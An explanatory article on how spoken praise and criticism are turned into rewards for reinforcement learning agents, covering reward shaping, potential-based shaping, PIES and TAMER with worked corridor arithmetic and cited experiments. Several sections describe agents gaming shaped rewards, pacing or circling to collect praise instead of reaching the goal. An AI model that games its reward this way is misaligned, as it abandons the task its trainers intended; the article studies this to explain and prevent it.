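# Turning spoken praise and criticism into rewards for a learning agent

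## From "good" and "wrong" to a number: the problem

In learning from evaluative feedback, a person trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by watching it act and judging what it just did. The person might say "that's right" or "no, this is wrong", or press one of two buttons, but does not tell the agent what to do instead. A remark is one such judgement, and silence is a step on which the person makes no remark.

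*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the wish to teach machines this way to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine's education could follow the normal teaching of a child. Part of the appeal is that judging a task is easier than doing it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the person to a sports coach, who usually cannot play at the athlete's level but whose comments still help.

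Learning algorithms run on numbers, so spoken feedback such as "that's right" has to be converted into numbers before they can use it. Zhang and colleagues list interpreting the signal correctly among the main challenges of the area. Researchers have proposed several interpretations, and each leads to a different algorithm.

### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it is in some state and picks an action. It then moves to a new state and receives a number, the task reward, from the environment. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which is often a probability for each action in each state.

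An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of four cells in a row and can move left or right. The run ends when it reaches the goal, cell 4. The step into the goal gives a task reward of 10, and every other step gives −1. If the agent moves left in cell 1, it hits the wall, stays where it is and still receives −1.

The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards, and in the corridor it is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects −1, −1 and 10, so its return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

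The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action there and acts by its policy afterwards. For the best policy, then, the Q-value of right in cell 1 is 6.2. If the agent goes left instead, it pays 1 and faces the same walk one step later, which comes to −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

| Cell | Q-value of right | Q-value of left |
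|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.58 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.2 |

Whether the Q-values favor one move over another depends partly on the discount factor. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a very similar one-dimensional world, with a reward of 1 at the goal and no cost per step. At a discount factor of 0, only the last move before the goal has any value. At 1, every move is worth the same, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so it can't use the Q-values to choose a direction. In the corridor, left and right in cell 1 are both worth −1 at a discount factor of 0. At 1, the step cost still separates them, 8 against 7.

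The agent knows none of these numbers at the start. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates them from experience by changing one entry of the table after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the task reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value in the table for any action a′ in that new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, and the bracketed term is the difference between that estimate and the old entry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference the update adds to the old entry.

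Learning this way is slow. If every entry starts at 0, α is 0.5 and the agent goes straight down the corridor on every run, the entry for right in cell 1 falls to −0.5 on the first run and −0.75 on the second. It rises to −0.2 on the third and turns positive only on the fourth, because the effect of the 10 at the goal moves back one cell per run. A bystander could have said on the first step that right was the correct move. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) bring in a human observer because agents have trouble matching actions with rewards in the distant future and so need too many trials.

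### What "that's right" leaves open

When the agent moves right in cell 1 and the person says "that's right", the first thing missing is the size of the reward. The remark could be worth 0.1, 1 or 10. If the learner adds it to the task reward, a 1 cancels the step penalty, while a 10 gives the first move almost as large a reward as reaching the goal. Asking the person for a finer score doesn't help much, because people find such scores hard to give. Arakawa and colleagues point this out and use only +1 and −1. The programmer can also tune the two values by hand, but Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, warn that the right values depend on the problem and are hard to find.

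Choosing the zero point is a separate problem from choosing the size. "Good" might mean better than nothing, better than usual, or the best possible. Q-values do not match any natural use of "good" and "wrong". Under the best policy, both moves in cell 1 have positive Q-values, so a person who says "wrong" to a move left is criticizing a move with a Q-value of 4.58. For a beginner that picks left or right at random with equal probability in every cell, the Q-values in cell 1 are about −0.57 for right and −2.28 for left. Both are negative, yet any sensible observer would still praise the move right.

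One way to make the signs match is to use the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the current policy does on average in that state. For the coin-tosser in cell 1, the advantage is about +0.86 for going right and −0.86 for going left. But once the agent always goes right, the advantage of going right is 0, and it is unclear what the person should say. Published methods differ on this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) treats praise as a positive advantage. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats "good" as an advantage of zero and "bad" as a negative advantage, and its training penalises the learner whenever it does not rank a "good" action first.

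Feedback can also arrive late. Suppose the agent goes right from cell 1 to cell 2, then goes left again before the person finishes speaking. A learner that attaches each remark to the latest action will take "that's right" as praise for going back. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call the alignment of feedback with actions "a challenge in itself". In the simulations of Arakawa and colleagues, 30% of the observer's remarks arrive on time, 60% arrive one step late and 10% arrive two steps late. Such remarks could do more harm than good when a learner treated them as immediate.

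A harder ambiguity is whether the person is judging the action or its result. When the agent arrives in cell 3, "good" could refer to the move it just made or to its new position next to the goal. *FRESH* (2020) collects remarks on actions and remarks on states separately. Even a remark that is clearly about the action may or may not account for later consequences. According to *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), it does, because the teacher knows the task and considers long-term effects, which an ordinary reward leaves out.

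If that assumption is false, learning can fail outright. TAMER, a method that trains an agent on remarks alone, has the agent take whichever action it predicts the person will rate highest, on the premise that the person has already counted future rewards. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that this produces a bad policy when the remarks are plain rewards. In the corridor, a person who scored each step by its immediate result would give −1 to both moves in cell 1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer right. Conversely, if the person has already counted future rewards and the learner also adds up later remarks, those rewards are counted twice.

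Finally, the remark covers one move in one cell, which is only one of the table's six entries, and leaves the other steps without a value. A common shortcut is to score silence as 0, although what a person means by silence can vary with the instructions they got. It also matters which steps get remarks. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) tests a related problem, where a learner sees the reward for only some of the states. In one small domain of 16 states, there are 120 ways to choose two states to label. The experiments trained policies on all possible choices at budgets of 20%, 40% and 60%, and at the same budget the choice of states made a large difference to the policy's performance.

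### Instructions, corrections and demonstrations

A teacher can also give signals other than judgements, and most of these are less ambiguous. Najar and Chetouani classify teaching signals by whether the teacher carries out the task and whether the signal concerns a past or future action. In a demonstration, the teacher carries out the task, for example by steering the agent from cell 1 to cell 4. An instruction names the next action, such as "go right". A correction comes after the action and names the one the agent should have taken, as in "you should have gone right". With evaluative feedback, the teacher also responds after the action but only grades it.

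In the corridor, "wrong" is almost a correction, since there are only two moves and ruling out one leaves the other. Arakawa and colleagues use a maze with four directions, where "wrong" still leaves three candidates, and the agent has to keep trying until it finds a move that earns praise. Najar and Chetouani describe this as the main limit of evaluative feedback, but they add that the agent can stop searching once the right action has been praised, which makes exploration easier to manage than in learning from task reward alone. More informative signals also require more work from the teacher, who in the most demanding case has to perform the whole task.

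Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as applied to language models, often uses another signal, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Najar and Chetouani count such preferences as a form of evaluative feedback, while Zhang and colleagues give them a category of their own. In a preference, the other output serves as the zero point, which a lone "good" lacks.

### Five readings of one "good"

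There are five main views of what the person has told the agent by saying "good" after it moved right in cell 1:

- The remark is a reward, a bonus on top of the −1, and the agent should seek more of such bonuses just as it seeks the 10 at the goal.
- The remark is a rating of the action's value, with the rest of the walk to the goal already counted in.
- The remark is a comparison: moving right was better than what this agent usually does in cell 1.
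- The remark is evidence, from a witness who is sometimes mistaken, that right is the correct action in cell 1.
- The remark is a message whose words matter, so that "good, the goal is that way" also has a bearing on cells 2 and 3.

A view of what the person meant does not yet settle where in the program the remark should go. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four stages. The agent starts from rewards, computes Q-values from them, derives a policy from the Q-values and uses the policy to choose an action, and a remark can enter at any of these points. (Some algorithms skip the Q-values and go from rewards to policy directly.)

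The same number has different effects depending on the stage at which the learner adds it. Suppose "good" counts as +1 every time the agent moves right in cell 1. With reward shaping, the learner adds the 1 to the task reward, so the step yields 0 instead of −1, and the Q-value of right in cell 1 rises from 6.2 to 7.2. The Q-values of left in cell 1 and left in cell 2 also rise, from 4.58 to 5.48, even though nobody praised those moves, because both leave the agent in cell 1, where it can earn the bonus by moving right. With Q-value shaping, the learner adds the 1 to the finished Q-value of right in cell 1, and the other five Q-values don't change.

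Policy shaping bypasses both kinds of number and changes the action probabilities directly. A learner that was undecided in cell 1 and trusts the person to be correct 80% of the time would now go right with probability 0.8. At the last stage, the choice of action, the signal overrides the agent's choice or narrows its options at that moment without changing its stored policy. Najar and Chetouani find this last approach mainly with guidance and instructions, which is to be expected because a "good" arrives after the choice.

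At the first three stages, the learner can use each remark directly or rely on a feedback model, H, learned from past remarks. H predicts what the person would say about any state and action, including those the person never commented on.

View and stage usually go together, but the literature is not consistent about this. Advise, an algorithm from 2013, uses the counts of "right" and "wrong" labels to estimate how likely each action is to be correct. Zhang and colleagues classify it under feedback as reward, while *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes Advise's input as direct labels on the policy. The second description fits better, since Advise multiplies action probabilities and does not change the reward.

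TAMER is also classified as both a reward method and a value method. Both labels fit when the discount factor is 0. The return is then just the next reward, so an action's reward equals its Q-value. With a discount factor above 0, the two interpretations differ because the agent also plans for the praise it expects later.

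## Feedback as reward: adding praise and blame to the task's rewards

On the first of the five views, "good" is a payment, and the learner adds it to whatever the environment pays for the same step:

R′ = R + F

Here R is the task reward, F is the number the programmer assigned to the remark, and R′ is the reward the agent learns from. If "good" is worth 10, the first step to the right in the corridor yields 9 instead of −1. This is reward shaping, which *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes as the standard method for using evaluative feedback.

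The main attraction of adding feedback to the task's rewards is simplicity. A learning algorithm needs a number after each step, and it works the same way even if part of that number came from a person. The programmer can use Q-learning or any other algorithm that learns from rewards, without building a model of the teacher.

A remark about one step also affects the entries for earlier steps. The earlier Q-learner's entry for right in cell 1 turned positive only on the fourth run. If a person says "good" once, after the move right in cell 2 on the first run, the entry for that move becomes 0.5 × (−1 + 10) = 4.5. On the second run, the update for right in cell 1 includes 0.9 × 4.5 from the cell ahead. The entry rises from −0.5 to about 1.3, turning positive two runs earlier than before, although nobody has commented on cell 1.

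The effect of mistaken feedback fades in the same way. If the person accidentally praises a bad move and never does so again, later updates for that move include only the task reward and expected future rewards, so they gradually return the move's stored value to what it would have been without the praise.

### A robot trained by voice

Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda (2010), in *Dynamic Reward Shaping*, built a system of this kind for spoken Spanish. A person watched a simulated robot learn to navigate and commented while it moved. A speech recogniser picked out the words, and a fixed table turned them into rewards:

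| Word | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| excelente | excellent | +50 |
| bien | good | +10 |
| mal | bad | −10 |
| terrible | terrible | −50 |
| objetivo | goal | +100 |

The robot learned with SARSA. The only difference from Q-learning is that the update uses the Q-value of the action the agent takes next instead of max Q(s′, a′). The robot added the spoken reward to r.

*Human Interaction for Effective Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by León, Tenorio and Morales, applied the method to a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. It kept the same rewards for the same five grades of remark. The task reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for leaving the working area and −1 for any other step. Over 12 repetitions, the arm learned much faster with human demonstrations and feedback than by reinforcement learning alone. These results don't isolate the effect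 of praise and blame, because every run with feedback also began with demonstrations, and the person could give commands such as "left" or "up" as well as judgements.

León and colleagues acknowledge that the signal has weaknesses. Recognition errors make the reward noisy, remarks come late, and people comment a lot at first but only occasionally afterwards. They also mention, as a possible benefit, that a person can create new goals by persistently praising certain states, but this is a risk if the robot is meant to finish the original task.

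### Paying the agent to walk back and forth

This can go wrong in the corridor. Suppose the person says "good" after every step right and nothing after a step left, and the programmer scores "good" as +10 and silence as 0. An agent that walks to the goal now collects rewards of 9, 9 and 20, so its return is 9 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 20 = 33.3.

Another agent steps right into cell 2, then left into cell 1, and repeats this forever, collecting 9 and −1 in turn. Each round trip is worth 9 − 0.9 = 8.1, and each later one counts 0.81 times as much as the one before it. The total is 8.1 / (1 − 0.81) = 42.6, which is more than an agent gets by reaching the goal.

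The best policy under these rewards goes right twice, earning praise each time, and then paces between cells 2 and 3 instead of finishing, for a return of 47.4. In cell 3, one step from the goal, turning back is worth 37.4 and finishing is worth 20.

Either of two changes makes the walk worth more than pacing. If the person also says "bad" after every step left, and "bad" counts as −10, the pacing agent's rewards alternate between 9 and −11 and its return falls to −4.7, while the walk's return stays at 33.3. If the person still says nothing after steps left but "good" counts as only +1, the walk's return is 8.9 and pacing's is again −4.7.

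| Signal added to the task reward | Walk to the goal | Pacing between cells 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | −10 |
| "Good" +10, silence 0 | 33.3 | 42.6 |
| "Good" +10, "bad" −10 | 33.3 | −4.7 |
| "Good" +1, silence 0 | 8.9 | −4.7 |

How small the number has to be depends on the task and the discount factor. In the corridor, the best policy is to pace once "good" is worth more than about 5.4. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers that threshold to about 2.3, because the agent gives more weight to future praise.

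The values in the voice robot's table could cause the same trouble. Suppose the corridor uses the arm's task rewards, 100 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, and the teacher praises steps right and ignores steps left. If each step right earns "bien" (+10), an agent in cell 3 still does better by finishing. If it earns "excelente" (+50), turning back and pacing forever is worth 226.8, more than the 200 for finishing, which includes the extra 100 for "objetivo".

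Shaping rewards have produced such loops in practice. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm taught a simulated agent to ride a bicycle and gave it extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. They reproduced the problem in a 20 × 20 grid, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. A program gave the agent +1 for every move right or down, from any cell. Over 100 episodes the agent took longer and longer to finish, because it had found a loop that earned it reward.

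The same experiment included a pole-balancing task, with a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole leaned. Adding the bonus directly did much less damage there, which makes sense because an agent can keep earning this bonus only by doing the task, which is to keep the pole balanced.

In all these cases a program gave the bonus, and a program will keep rewarding the same useless move indefinitely. Whether human teachers would also keep praising a robot that paces up and down would have to be tested separately.

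Later systems still add feedback to the task's reward, but they use predictions from a learned feedback model H instead of the raw remarks. *FRESH* adds a bonus only when the agent's action is the one with H's highest rating and H's confidence is above a threshold. The threshold limits the harm from wrong predictions, but it doesn't stop the agent from looping to collect bonuses, since H's predictions can be correct and highly confident at every step of a loop.

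### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A pacing agent profits because it gets paid for going right and pays nothing back for going left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping in which the agent always pays back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

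F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares the potential to a landscape over the states. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it for descending, so no round trip gives a net gain.

Suppose cells 1, 2 and 3 in the corridor have potentials of 10, 20 and 30, and the goal has a potential of 0. The step right from cell 1 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and the step right from cell 2 gives 7. The step back from cell 2 to cell 1 gives 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11, and the step into the goal gives −30.

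Shaping adds 8 + 0.9 × 7 − 0.81 × 30 = −10 to the walk's return and (8 − 0.9 × 11) / 0.19 = −10 to the pacing agent's. The walk's return falls from 6.2 to −3.8 and the pacing agent's from −10 to −20, so the walk is still better by 16.2.

The two sums agree because nearly everything in them cancels. Written out, the discounted shaping rewards along any path are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

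The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel, as do the terms for every later state before s_T. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. On an endless path, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches 0 as long as the potentials are bounded and the discount factor is below 1. On a path that ends at the goal, it is 0 because the goal's potential is 0. The discounted total of every plan that starts in cell 1 therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(cell 1), and the best plan stays the best.

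Bahrpeyma's (2026) review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in a task that ends, the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions, and that the usual way to ensure this is to set the potential to 0 at every end state. If the corridor's goal had a potential of 40, an agent that walks to the goal would keep an extra 0.729 × 40 = 29.2 that the pacing agent never gets. This does no harm when the task has one desirable goal, but in a task with several endings it could make the wrong one look best.

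Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, no other kind of shaping reward on transitions is sure to preserve the best policy. So "good" = +1 is harmless in this corridor only because of the corridor's particular numbers.

A potential-based signal must shift both plans by the same amount, which gives a test for the earlier schemes. "Good" at +10 with silence at 0 adds 27.1 to the walk and 52.6 to the loop. At +1, it adds 2.7 and 5.3. Praise without blame favors the loop at any size, but small praise is too weak to change the ranking. With "bad" at −10, the scheme adds 27.1 and 5.3, which also fails the test, though the error now favors the goal.

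Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues use the same theory to argue that their robot will converge to a good policy. They accept that single remarks can be wrong or inconsistent but assume that the remarks are potential-based on average. Averaging does reduce the effect of random errors. If the recogniser turned one "bien" in five into "mal", a "bien" would still be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. But averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as a teacher's habit of praising progress and ignoring retreat. A safer reason to expect convergence is that people eventually stop commenting. From then on, the robot learns from the task reward alone, and the earlier remarks affect it only through the Q-values it has already learned.

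Wiewiora similarly proved that a learner with potential-based shaping behaves exactly like a learner without shaping whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). In the corridor, the programmer could drop the shaping reward and start both entries for cell 1 at 10, both for cell 2 at 20 and both for cell 3 at 30. For the first step right, the shaped learner computes an error of −1 + 8 = 7. The unshaped learner computes −1 + 0.9 × 20 − 10, which is also 7. The two keep making identical changes as long as they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their rule for choosing depends only on differences between Q-values, as most common rules do.

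Potential-based advice thus amounts to a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. This is why it is safe and why its benefit is limited. A bad guess can slow learning, and Wiewiora warns that initial Q-values below the true ones can make the search for a goal extremely long. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed over ordinary shaping rewards. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, which helps when nobody knows how large a reward to assign to "good".

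The guarantee also preserves any mistakes in the task reward. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) addresses tasks where the programmer got the reward wrong. It trains a model to predict the user's feedback and adds the model's output, times a weight λ, to the environment's reward. The feedback is meant to change the best policy, so a shaping method that could never change it couldn't correct the error.

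### Can remarks become potentials?

Where the task reward is right, it would be useful to have remarks in potential form, but people don't naturally give them that way. With the potentials above, the step into the goal has a shaping reward of −30, the largest penalty in the corridor. A teacher who followed the formula would have to say "terrible" just as the agent succeeds. The voice robot's table instead assigns a reward of 100 to "objetivo".

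Remarks about places are easier to convert than remarks about moves. If a person says that cell 3 is a good place to be, the programmer can set its potential to 10 and leave the others at 0. The agent then earns 9 for entering cell 3 and loses 10 for leaving it, in either direction, so it gains nothing by going in and out. Bahrpeyma describes similar work from 2021 by Okudo and Yamada, who asked users for intermediate states on the way to the goal, which people can supply more easily than a potential function.

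Most remarks are about actions, though. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended potentials to state-action pairs. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. Because the potential now differs between actions in the same state, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before it compares them.

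Setting Φ(s, a) equal to the praise punishes the agent for the praised move. For example, if the person has praised only moving right in cell 1, and Φ(1, right) is 10, the shaping reward for that move is 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the teacher could avoid this by also specifying potentials for everything that can follow the praised move, but that would require knowing how the environment works.

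Their own solution lets the agent find the potential. Let R† be the reward the person would like to give, such as +10 for right. Alongside its Q-values, the agent learns a second table Φ, using −R† as the reward. Once that table has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ Φ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the potential-based shaping reward on the left equals the praise the person wanted to give. As Φ changes during learning, the method uses its newest value for the next state and the previous one for the current state. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials over states can change over time in this way without affecting the best policy. It was argued that if Φ starts at 0, the agent doesn't even have to add anything back to its Q-values.

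In the grid where adding praise directly had trapped the agent, the new method learned faster than an agent without advice. It was also the quickest of five variants at balancing the pole.

The same group tried it with real people in *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015). Volunteers watched a Mario character learn a video game at 25 decisions per second and pressed a key whenever it did something good. They did this for the first five episodes, and Mario then played another 95 alone. The volunteers commented on only 1.5% of the decisions, about 45 in each trial, but Mario averaged about 400 points during the advice phase, compared with −376 without advice. The cumulative score, averaged over 21 runs for each condition, was 470 with no advice, 677 with advisors who didn't know how the program represented the game, and 774 with experts.

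*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the mathematical guarantee behind the method is wrong. Anna Harutyunyan, the original paper's first author, is one of its co-authors. The shaping rewards along a path cancel, leaving only minus the potential at the start of the path. The original proof used the initial potential, which was 0. But a Q-value learned at step 5,000 describes a path that begins at step 5,000, when the potential is no longer 0.

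The corridor example shows the error. If an agent always walks right and gets +10 of praise for each step, its second table settles at −27.1, −19 and −10 for right in cells 1, 2 and 3. The shaping reward for each step right is then exactly 10, the same as if the programmer had added the praise directly. In cell 3, the agent's shaped Q-values are 20 for finishing and 23.3 for turning back, so it will turn back. Adding the current potentials, −10 and −17.1, gives the original Q-values of 10 and 6.2, which favor finishing.

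Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw in a grid of 2 × 2 cells with an advisor that rewarded moves away from the goal. An agent using the 2015 method didn't settle on the shortest route, even with extra exploration. An agent that added the current potential back found that route. But with a good advisor, this corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The potential for praised moves keeps falling as praise accumulates, so the latest value is lower than the values behind the earlier shaping rewards. Adding this lower value back takes away more than the agent received and discourages the moves the person had praised.

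The Mario scores and the faster learning in the grid are still valid experimental results. Behboudian and colleagues also found that the 2015 method sped up learning when the advice was good. The original experiments didn't include misleading advice, so the failure didn't appear in them.

Their replacement, called policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, gives up on changing the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and keeps the advice in the separate table Φ. It then picks the action with the highest value of

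Q(s, a) − ξ Φ(s, a)

The minus sign is there because Φ accumulates negative praise. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the advice has no direct influence on the agent's choices. PIES found the best route in the small grid even with the bad advisor, and good advice sped up learning in both the large grid and the pole-balancing task. However, the experimenters tuned the speed of the fade to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, they faded out the bad advisor over 5 episodes and the good one over 50. Someone training a robot at home wouldn't know in advance how good their advice would be.

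Fading out a potential-based reward takes more care than fading out PIES. Bahrpeyma notes that multiplying the whole shaping reward by a shrinking weight breaks the cancellation. Each potential needs its own weight, which makes the shaping reward γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w is the weight when the agent leaves s and w′ is the weight when it arrives in s′.

In that review, none of the four methods that learn from a person's running commentary adds the remarks to the task reward. TAMER and its deep-learning version don't use a task reward, and the other two act on the policy or its updates. Bahrpeyma says this describes the selected literature and doesn't prove that adding remarks can't work. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* reports that methods which act on the policy have generally outperformed reward shaping because they avoid the convergence problems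 caused by changing the reward function.

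## Feedback as the value of an action: TAMER and Q-value shaping

An agent that treats "good" as a reward looks for ways to get it again, which is how it ends up pacing the corridor. On the second of the five views, the remark is a rating of the move rather than a reward to accumulate. The person has already considered where the move leads, so the agent only has to prefer moves with high ratings.

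*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) illustrates this with checkers. A program that learns from task reward gets 0 for every move until the game ends, and then has to work out which moves won or lost it. A person watching can call a move bad because it will cause trouble later, even before any piece is captured. If remarks carry this kind of judgement, the program can skip working out which moves mattered, which is the hard part of reinforcement learning. It only needs to predict the label of the next move from the moves already labelled, which is ordinary supervised learning.

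Knox and colleagues also argue against adding remarks to the task reward. Once the two are summed, the agent again has to trace the total back to earlier steps, so the remark loses its main advantage. Someone also has to set the size of a remark relative to the task reward, for every task and probably for every trainer. Standard theory also assumes that a reward follows a fixed rule and depends only on the current state and action, but remarks come late, and people tend to expect more as the learner improves.

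Najar and Chetouani trace the idea back to Dorigo and Colombetti, who in 1994 set the discount factor to 0 for a trainer's feedback.

### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2008. The name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", and the agent never sees a task reward. In the version that Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe, the agent repeats four operations at every step:

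1. It adds up the remarks since the last step into a number h, with each press of the praise key positive and each press of the blame key negative.
2. If h is not 0, it compares h with what the feedback model H predicted for its last action, and shifts the prediction by a fraction of the error.
3. It looks at its new state and uses H to predict the person's remark for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

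Suppose that in the corridor every entry of H starts at 0, a remark is worth +1 or −1, and each update corrects half of the error. The agent goes left in cell 1 and the person says "wrong". H for that move falls to −0.5, so right now has the higher value, 0. The agent then goes right and hears "good", and H for right rises to 0.5. One "good" for moving right in each cell is enough to teach the agent the whole route, whereas the Q-learner without help needed four runs before its entry for the first move became positive.

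Only the order of the predictions within a cell matters, so the agent behaves the same whether "good" is worth 0.5 or 50, as long as remarks are its only source of information. Steps without a remark leave H unchanged, because the person may be distracted or may have stopped training the agent.

The agent makes no random moves. Knox and Stone found that criticism makes it explore enough, because each "wrong" lowers the prediction for an action until another action has the highest prediction. This depends on the trainer knowing which actions are good. If a person praises an acceptable move because they don't know of a better one, nothing prompts the agent to try other moves.

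Almost every Tetris board is new, so instead of storing H in a table, TAMER computes it as a weighted sum of features that describe how a placement changes the board. Each remark adjusts the weights, so one "wrong" also lowers the prediction for similar placements on other boards. When actions come too fast for a person to judge each one, TAMER divides the credit for a remark among the last few actions.

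Knox and colleagues also tried a model that rated states instead of actions, but it produced no appreciable learning. They explain that a trainer who rates states has to rank all the states in the task correctly, whereas a trainer who rates actions only has to rate the best action in each state highest.

### Tetris, a car in a valley, and bowling

Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents and counted only each person's third session, treating the first two as practice. By their third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. An earlier reinforcement learner cleared 5 lines by its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50. Knox and Stone's own agent using SARSA(λ), a variant of SARSA that also updates earlier steps, reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games.

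The TAMER agents also stopped improving early. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could play any better. A genetic algorithm that searched for good playing rules reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, though it had learned nothing in the first 500.

The second task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to climb one of them. The task reward, which TAMER ignored, was −1 per step. Nineteen people trained agents for 20 episodes at a time. On average, their agents beat a SARSA(λ) learner tuned for a quick start. For the first five episodes they also beat a SARSA(λ) learner tuned for 20 episodes, which then caught up. With the five worst trainers, TAMER did somewhat worse than the learner tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did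 at least as well as the other fifteen.

In both tasks, the agent learns quickly at first but its performance plateaus at a low level, as one would expect if the remarks are informative but the person is not an expert.

In 2018, Warnell and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from images. Their system, Deep TAMER, learned the Atari game Bowling from 15 minutes of feedback and then scored better than people.

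### Should the agent add up future praise?

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone compared TAMER's discount factor of 0 with higher ones. They noticed that earlier systems had also used low discount factors for human feedback, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, though no one had pointed this out. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second in the future counted for only 13.4% of its value.

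Their first experiment reused the 19 feedback models from Mountain Car. Each model supplied the reward for a new learner, which trained at 15 different discount factors for 4,000 episodes. At a discount factor of 1, the car never reached the top within the limit of 400 steps with any of the 19 models. At 0.99, it never did with 18 of them. Yet with every model, the learner collected more predicted praise per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, because it had found a loop that kept earning praise.

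Those trainers had been working with an agent that looked only at the next remark, and they may have adapted to it. In the second experiment, people therefore trained agents that already used the discount factor under test. The task was a grid of 30 cells with a shortest route of 19 moves, and 42 people took part over the web. Agents that gave more weight to future praise were less likely to reach the goal five times within the 300-step limit. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), as was the difference between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not (p = 0.44), but those groups had only 10 and 8 people.

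Knox and Stone blame this on trainers praising more than they criticise in tasks where reaching the goal ends the episode, and with it the praise. In earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than criticism, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. After the grid experiment, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained a loop with positive total feedback. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

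The corridor shows how the discount factor alone can decide the outcome. Suppose that remarks are the only reward, with "good" worth 10 for every step right and silence worth 0. In cell 3, finishing is worth 10. Turning back and pacing between cells 2 and 3 is worth

10γ / (1 − γ²)

which exceeds 10 once γ is above about 0.62. Changing the size of "good" doesn't move this threshold, because it multiplies both sides. At a discount factor of 0, turning back is worth nothing and the agent finishes.

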